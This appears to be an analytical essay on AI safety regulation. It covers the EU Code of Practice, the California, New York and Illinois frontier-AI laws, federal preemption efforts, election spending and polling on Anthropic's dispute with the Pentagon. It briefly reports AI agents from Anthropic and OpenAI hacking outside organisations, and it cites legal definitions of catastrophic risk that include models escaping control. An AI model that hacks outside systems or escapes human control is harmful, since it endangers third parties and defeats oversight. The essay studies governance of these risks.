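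That justification goes into a model report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time a model goes on sale. The report contains the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, the system prompt, a list of topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A developer may redact only what its own country's national security laws require it to, which could give the US government some say over what the AI Office sees. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

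The deadlines for reporting incidents are short. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

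The European code accepts some practices that the Pentagon regards as obstacles. Its examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse certain requests, and it lists usage restrictions among the ways to keep a risk acceptable. The code was not written with military customers in mind, but a developer that follows its advice by limiting what people can do with a model may give the US defence secretary grounds to designate the developer a supply-chain risk.

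CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the *Safety & Security Chapter* the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape norms elsewhere. In a statement accompanying the chapter, its drafters called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Who signed and who refused

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but none of the large Chinese developers. OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

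xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety". It objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright rules in particular. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports. He objected on legal grounds that the code created uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it could slow down AI in Europe and hurt European companies. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code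 of Practice*, notes that Meta had already criticised the Commission's work in this area for stifling innovation.

These choices do not closely match the companies' branding. xAI accepted the same safety commitments as Anthropic, even though it markets Grok as less restrained. The parts it rejected had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal shows that a company could decline, but the Commission had made declining inconvenient.

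### What a signature buys

In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the code, the European Commission calls adherence a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" and offers signatories "increased trust". This trust means officials will concentrate on checking whether a signatory adheres to the code. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's and accounting for the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the company does.

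| | Developer that adheres to the code | Developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Same | Same |
| Showing compliance | Follow the code | Other adequate means, such as a gap analysis |
| Supervision | Mainly checks on adherence to the code | Possibly more requests for information and model access |
| Maximum fine | Same | Same |
| Setting the fine | Commission must consider code commitments and may reduce the fine | No code commitments to consider |

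The AI Office also gave signatories a one-year grace period, which ended on 2 August 2026. If they did not put every commitment into practice immediately, the office would assume good faith and help them rather than treat them as having broken their commitments.

The law does not guarantee signatories smaller fines, although Bertuzzi reported an expectation that they would receive them. Article 101 obliges the Commission to take into account commitments "made in relevant codes of practice", but does not require it to lower the fine. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" grant a reduction depending on the circumstances, and only for commitments the company has implemented. A company that signed and then did little therefore has a weak claim to a reduction. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

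The expected saving from the discount can be estimated as α*rF*, where α is the probability of a fine *F* and *r* is the share by which a company's commitments reduce it. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. With a 5% annual chance of that fine and a 20% reduction, the expected saving would be €15 million a year. The 5% and the 20% are invented, since the guidelines give no percentage and the Commission has no record of such fines. Even a much larger discount, though, would be a modest benefit for a company of that size. Lighter supervision may matter more from year to year. A signature would be most useful if it helped a developer avoid a recall, but Article 93 contains no concession for signatories.

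### Goodwill with a legal basis

Moral capital depends on sincerity in Godfrey's theory, but the code largely removes the need to judge it. The Commission bases its trust on signatories' openness about their safety measures. OpenAI, which signed partly to expand in Europe, gets the same treatment as a company that signed purely out of conviction.

This makes the credit more dependable than informal credit. American officials praised Claude and then banned it within a few weeks, though Anthropic's two usage limits hadn't changed. A European official who disliked Anthropic would have wide discretion over how severely to treat it, but would still have to apply Article 101, and the company could appeal to a court.

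The credit is also less distinctive. Anthropic has spent years issuing warnings and revising its safety framework, but its signature earns it the same credit as xAI's. A distinctive reputation can win a company customers and employees, but signing a code open to every developer gives it no advantage over the other signatories. Godfrey would probably not count much of this credit as moral capital, because the code is a voluntary way to meet mandatory duties.

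A developer can earn some of the credit late. If the AI Office opens a formal dialogue with a company about a dangerous model, the company can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter. If it later fines the company, Article 101 requires it to take that kind of commitment into account also. A company that kept quiet about safety until it was in trouble can therefore still benefit, and consumers in Wagner and colleagues' research found that order of events less hypocritical. This makes an early reputation for care worth somewhat less in Brussels than it would be if late commitments earned nothing.

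### A standard to enforce

The regulator can also use a signatory's promises to decide what to look for. Each year the signatory must assess whether it has followed its own framework and list any departures from it, with reasons. Few companies would volunteer such a document to a hostile official, because it could help the Commission prove negligence by showing that the developer knew about a weakness before anything went wrong.

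Article 101 covers infringements of the Act and failures to cooperate with the Commission, so breaking the code is not in itself an offence. But a signatory that breaks the code loses its easiest way to prove compliance, and it will already have handed over much of the evidence against itself. This is similar to the hypocrisy penalty, but in law. Refusing to sign only partly avoids these consequences. Meta has made no promises under the code, but the Commission still suggests using the code as the standard for a company in its position.

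A developer that keeps every commitment could still be fined. Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, a more formal technical rule approved by the EU, creates a legal presumption that a developer complies. The code is meant to serve until such standards exist. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company may withdraw its signature at any time, though it would then need another way to show compliance.

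Regulators therefore give credit for particular commitments and for evidence that a company has kept them. The text of the Act gives no weight to a company's general image. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the whole code, but the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

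### European objections

Many objections to the Act come from inside Europe. In the summer of 2025, several European AI companies asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission declined. Mistral, one of those companies, later signed the code. A company can reasonably want the simplest way to comply with a law it considers premature.

The campaign for delay later succeeded in part. The Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, explaining that consultations in 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and their makers are often ordinary businesses rather than AI laboratories.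 The most advanced models got no such delay, and the AI Office acquired its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as planned. European governments were evidently more willing to relax the rules for their own industries than for a handful of mostly American developers. They may have judged the most advanced models to be more dangerous, but this was also the easier choice politically.

The safety chapter's drafters also worried about overreach. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But computing power is getting cheaper, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. If it does not, Sacks's complaint that safety rules burden smaller companies will gain force in Europe. The code's lighter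 reporting requirements for small and medium-sized firms would only partly address the problem.

One can also object that the developers got too much of what they wanted. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, inadvertently gave this objection some support. She recommended the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Stakeholders include more than companies, and the drafters did take comments from civil society and independent experts. But regulators do not usually promote a rule to companies by saying that it suits them.

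The code's text partly supports this objection. Developers choose their own capability tiers, decide what level of risk is acceptable and conduct most of the tests. The four risks that every signatory must consider do not include discrimination, privacy or harm to public mental health. The code offers these only as examples for developers to use when making their own lists, so a company could conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Heidy Khlaaf accused Anthropic of neglecting these present-day harms in favour of distant catastrophes, and the code sets similar priorities.

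A single fixed set of tests would be difficult to write and soon out of date, because models change every few months. Letting developers propose the standards makes more sense if a competent regulator can reject bad ones. The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to do this. In 2025 they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they complained that urgent deadlines left its employees no time to follow developments at the frontier. An understaffed office would have to take much of what developers tell it on trust, and a company's general reputation might then matter more than it should under the Act.

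### The British position

The drafters cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of how to hire. It had its own headhunters, paid technical staff far more than the government normally does and recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The drafters added that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce".

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, the same year Lutnick renamed the American counterpart. Both new names shifted the emphasis from "safety" to terms that sound less political. The EU kept the word in the title of the code's third chapter.

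The institute enforces no regulation, so it cannot reward cooperation with lower fines or lighter supervision. A developer that cooperates may gain useful advice and the good opinion of some well-informed officials. If one of its models then causes harm, that good opinion will help only if the officials remember the cooperation and ministers listen to them.

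## How US states turn safety commitments into legal duties

Congress has not passed a law on how developers must manage the risks of the most advanced AI models, so California, New York and Illinois have each enacted their own since September 2025. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers invented the safety framework, and all three laws now require one. The developer still decides most of what its framework promises, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises or misleading people about them.

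### Three similar laws

California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to recommend a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

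The law, published in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

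SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Anthropic's leaked federal bill used similar figures.

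In its framework, a large developer must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft, and manages the risks of using them internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's emergency office regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

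New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely tracks California's law. The amendment replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the state also gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to write further rules. That power could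 eventually matter more than the smaller fines, because the office can add detail without returning to the legislature.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

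| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
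| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Separate limits for first and later violations |

California came close to requiring audits too. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators dropped that requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments.

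### How a broken promise becomes an offence

Suppose a developer's framework promises that before each new model is released, outside experts will test whether it can help with biological weapons. A rival is about to launch a competing model, the testers need three more weeks, and the developer releases its model without waiting.

In 2024, this would mainly have hurt the developer's reputation, and only if someone such as an employee or journalist had exposed it. Consumer protection law already prohibited deceptive claims, but a prosecutor would have had to build a case on a voluntary policy full of caveats. The developer could also have removed the promise from its website the night before the launch.

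Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, so the release is itself a violation. California's attorney general does not have to show that the model hurt anyone or that a customer relied on the promise. The developer's launch report must also describe the outside evaluators' involvement. Saying that they finished their work would be a false statement and a second violation, while admitting that they had not would provide evidence of the first. Together, the two violations could cost the developer $2 million. An employee responsible for managing such risks could report the matter to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

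The developer can avoid violating the law by changing its framework before the launch, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force, and publicly gave its reasons, much as the law would require.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This limits the legal risk, but a company that lied about its voluntary policy could still be fined. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever those statements appear.

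An exception covers inaccurate safety claims that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It does not cover a failure to follow the company's framework, so sincerity, which Godfrey thought essential to moral capital, does not excuse a broken commitment.

The fines are tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue is running at $65 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that much revenue would be almost $2 billion. A developer that had marketed itself on safety would probably suffer more from the judgment than from the fine, because a court would have found that it had not done what it promised.

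### What earlier promises are worth

The laws give a modest advantage to developers that already had frameworks, most obviously because they have less work to do. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer with an established framework mainly had to check it against the law's list of topics and fill the gaps. SB 53 also lets developers put the required information about a new model in the model card they would have published anyway. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue without a framework has to create the whole process.

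SB 53 is meant to encourage care, but it has a serious weakness: a company with a more careful framework faces greater legal risk for the same conduct. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for what it promises. A company that says it will "consider" outside testing where appropriate has made a promise that is hard to break. If another company names the tests, the testers and the deadlines, the attorney general can check each promise against what happened. That company's lawyers therefore have good reason to make the next version of its framework vaguer.

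Illinois's audits make specific promises even riskier, because auditors will check developers against their own commitments. The audits may also help developers who make such promises, since a published report could show customers how little a rival's framework promises. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers could then not reduce their exposure simply by promising very little.

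SB 53 also would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. It also argued that without a legal requirement, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclose less. This is a strong argument for turning voluntary promises into law, and Anthropic's own conduct supported it five months later, when the company cited competition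 in dropping its promise to pause.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version of this idea, which allows California to accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's own.

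Meta called SB 53 a positive step after it was signed. A few weeks earlier, the company had set up a political fund to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found some of the law's provisions thoughtful, but argued that states should not regulate how companies develop AI and that doing so could squeeze out start-ups. The firm had also argued that many state AI laws might violate the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

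In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark criticized the original RAISE Act as too broad and worried that its multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law after Hochul agreed to bring it closer to California's. They also publicly backed the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. By then two states already required frameworks, so the Illinois bill added fewer new burdens, though its audit requirement was new.

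Republicans also voted for these laws. The Illinois bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to AnIntent. Support in California was more mixed. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, but that vote is weak evidence of Republican support for compulsory frameworks, because the Assembly added the duty to publish them later. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows.

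### Washington tries to stop the states

The federal effort to override state law (preemption) began before any of these laws existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget package. Senators then tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, led an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 on 1 July.

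Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that result suggests. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Many Republicans who sided with the states were also concerned about children, musicians whose voices AI can imitate, or states' general right to govern themselves, and were not necessarily endorsing safety frameworks.

Republican leaders tried again in November to block state enforcement of AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they hoped to add the provision to the annual defence bill, but they failed. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud.

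Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, as saying the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had said before Trump signed the order that only Congress could preempt the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

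The administration also put pressure on Republican legislators. In early 2026 it lobbied against an AI transparency bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature. In a framework published in March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

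Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring and lending, and not with catastrophic risk. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people. The lawsuits may have helped the administration get the law weakened without winning in court, although Colorado's governor had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it.

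Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that White House officials mostly dismissed AI's national security risks and concentrated on preempting state safety laws until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's warnings about its own model may therefore have done more to advance regulation in Washington than its support for state bills did, but the model also led the government to impose export controls on Anthropic.

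### Election money on both sides

The two sides also fought over who would write the federal law. They spent mostly through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

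Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI publicly supported a state safety law in Illinois while its president financed a campaign for a national standard that would override such laws. Brockman was spending his own money, but his donation makes it harder to judge how committed OpenAI is to the laws it supports.

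The opposing network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. Its founders are the former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the affiliated group Public First Action, 20 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The donation is one of the more expensive things Anthropic has done for its safety branding, but a sceptic could equally call it an attempt to choose its own regulators.

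The networks' biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both Anthropic and OpenAI and promised to regulate them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

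The networks were more cautious in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million of a war chest that had started at around $100 million. These were some of the results in competitive races:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, from a Leading the Future group and a group that supports data centres | Lost |
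| Nebraska, Senate | About $274,000 from Public First for the Republican Pete Ricketts | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | About $260,000 from Leading the Future for the Democrat Jared Moskowitz | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | About $857,000 from Public First for the Republican Scott Singer | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | About $590,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican Aaron Flint | Conceded |

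In the Florida race, the network that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican and the one that wants lighter rules supported the Democrat. Both networks have a separate arm for each party, and neither treats AI regulation as one party's cause.

Overall, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the vote, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Most of the super PACs' money came from cryptocurrency companies, though, and Democrats did well across the country. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. The results give little reason to think that voters were choosing between safety frameworks, but Democrats did win control of Congress.

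### Preemption after the midterms

The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws had already narrowed before the election. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would preempt so much state law that it would do more harm than good.

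Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has a more limited preemption clause. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the act would leave in place general laws, protections for children, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. Even so, those three areas are most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover.

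On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people better. Illinois, for instance, might be able to keep a stricter audit. Deciding which law protects people better could be hard if a state demanded faster incident reports but imposed smaller fines.

Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light federal law, but it could also produce none. At the end of November 2026, Congress had preempted none of the three state laws, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect on 1 January.

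## Whether voters, customers and investors are divided as officials are

The lopsided votes for Illinois's AI law suggest that many Republicans do not share the White House's dislike of safety rules. In national polls, too, majorities in both parties want the government to restrain AI. But Republican opinion shifts when a pollster mentions an opponent, such as China or a company that has defied the Pentagon.

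### Agreement about rules

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. The two partners paid for the survey themselves. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error for Republicans was 4.7 points (AP-NORC, 2026), so a majority of them probably, though not certainly, held this view. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

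In an October poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from the previous December, and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Democrats and Republicans agree most closely on specific rules. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June, during the dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models. Its report *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found almost equal support in both parties for compulsory disclosure of safety tests, independent reviews and a government power to block dangerous models. These measures are close to what California requires, what Illinois will require from 2028, and what Anthropic asked Congress for, also in June.

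| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Developers must disclose safety test results | 90% | 88% | Verasight |
| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
| The government should be able to block a risky model | 83% | 80% | Verasight |

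Support is near 90% partly because of how the questions were asked. Few people will object to publishing safety tests if nobody mentions a drawback, and Verasight's summary mentions none. But Republicans gave nearly the same answers as Democrats to the same questions, even though they are less alarmed about AI. In a September poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People can support safety testing without thinking the risks are very serious.

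Neither party has a consistent lead on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, and found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. When AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

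Politicians can safely ignore some of this. In Navigator's October survey, 21% of respondents put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share had tripled since December, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### China and the Pentagon

Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and many of his voters share that worry. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. AP-NORC also found that the parties agreed about human control but diverged over competition with other countries. Just under half of all adults called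 competing with China highly important, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Republicans gave priority to safety over innovation by 73% to 18% in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. The margin is very large, but the published results name no sponsor, which is a reason for caution. Innovation is also an abstract good, and Republicans might answer differently if the alternative to safety were losing to China. In the same survey, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, so many may still be open to persuasion by either side.

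Republican support for limits on AI falls much further when a company imposes them against the government's wishes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think-tank that generally favours light regulation, sponsored a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted online on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 81% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Anthropic was defending almost the same limit on autonomous weapons.

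Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for progressives, surveyed 1,541 registered voters online on 8–12 March, shortly after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It told them that Anthropic's rules limited military uses of its technology to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were unsure.

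| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit uses of their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | ITIF |
| Companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | ITIF |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | ITIF |
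| The government should not use emergency laws to force companies to comply | 57% | 29% | ITIF |
| Sides with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | 78% | 14% | Change Research |

Republican agreement falls from 65% on a general principle to 14% when the question names a company in conflict with a named Republican official. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic held across party lines, but 62% of the Republicans it polled sided with Hegseth. One of them compared Anthropic's restrictions on customers to a fork-maker forbidding them to eat right-handed.

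Differences between the two surveys can't be traced to a single cause. In the time between them, Trump attacked Anthropic publicly and the Pentagon carried out its threat. The surveys also questioned different groups, since ITIF asked about penalties only among people who had heard of the dispute. Of the Republicans in that group, 44% called the penalties necessary and 39% called them overreach. Some of the later gap could reflect a considered view that a contractor should do as the military asks.

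Verasight ran a small experiment on the effect of a politician's name. It asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a randomly chosen group that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. That 11-point drop is substantial but far too small to explain the whole fall in the table. Hegseth's name would presumably have the opposite effect, making his position more attractive to Republicans.

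### Anthropic's place in the reputation rankings

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, seems to contradict all this. In May 2026 Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. Axios reports that Republicans' and Democrats' scores differed by one point for Anthropic and by 12 points for OpenAI, which Republicans scored higher than Democrats did. Two years earlier, the gap for OpenAI was one point.

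Democrats and Republicans differed more over OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the Pentagon, than over the company the president had attacked, and OpenAI's reputation is weaker among Democrats. Opinion of Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies has also become more partisan. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the general shift to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power and to the administration's embrace of AI. It raises the possibility that AI is becoming an issue on which companies can no longer stay neutral, as DEI was a few years ago.

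The ranking is good evidence that a company can be known for safety and still be respected by people in both parties, but it is poor evidence about the effect of the Pentagon dispute. Harris collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, mostly before Trump's ban on 27 February. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, said that AI firms had all shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic". But Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, so it has no earlier score to measure a shift from.

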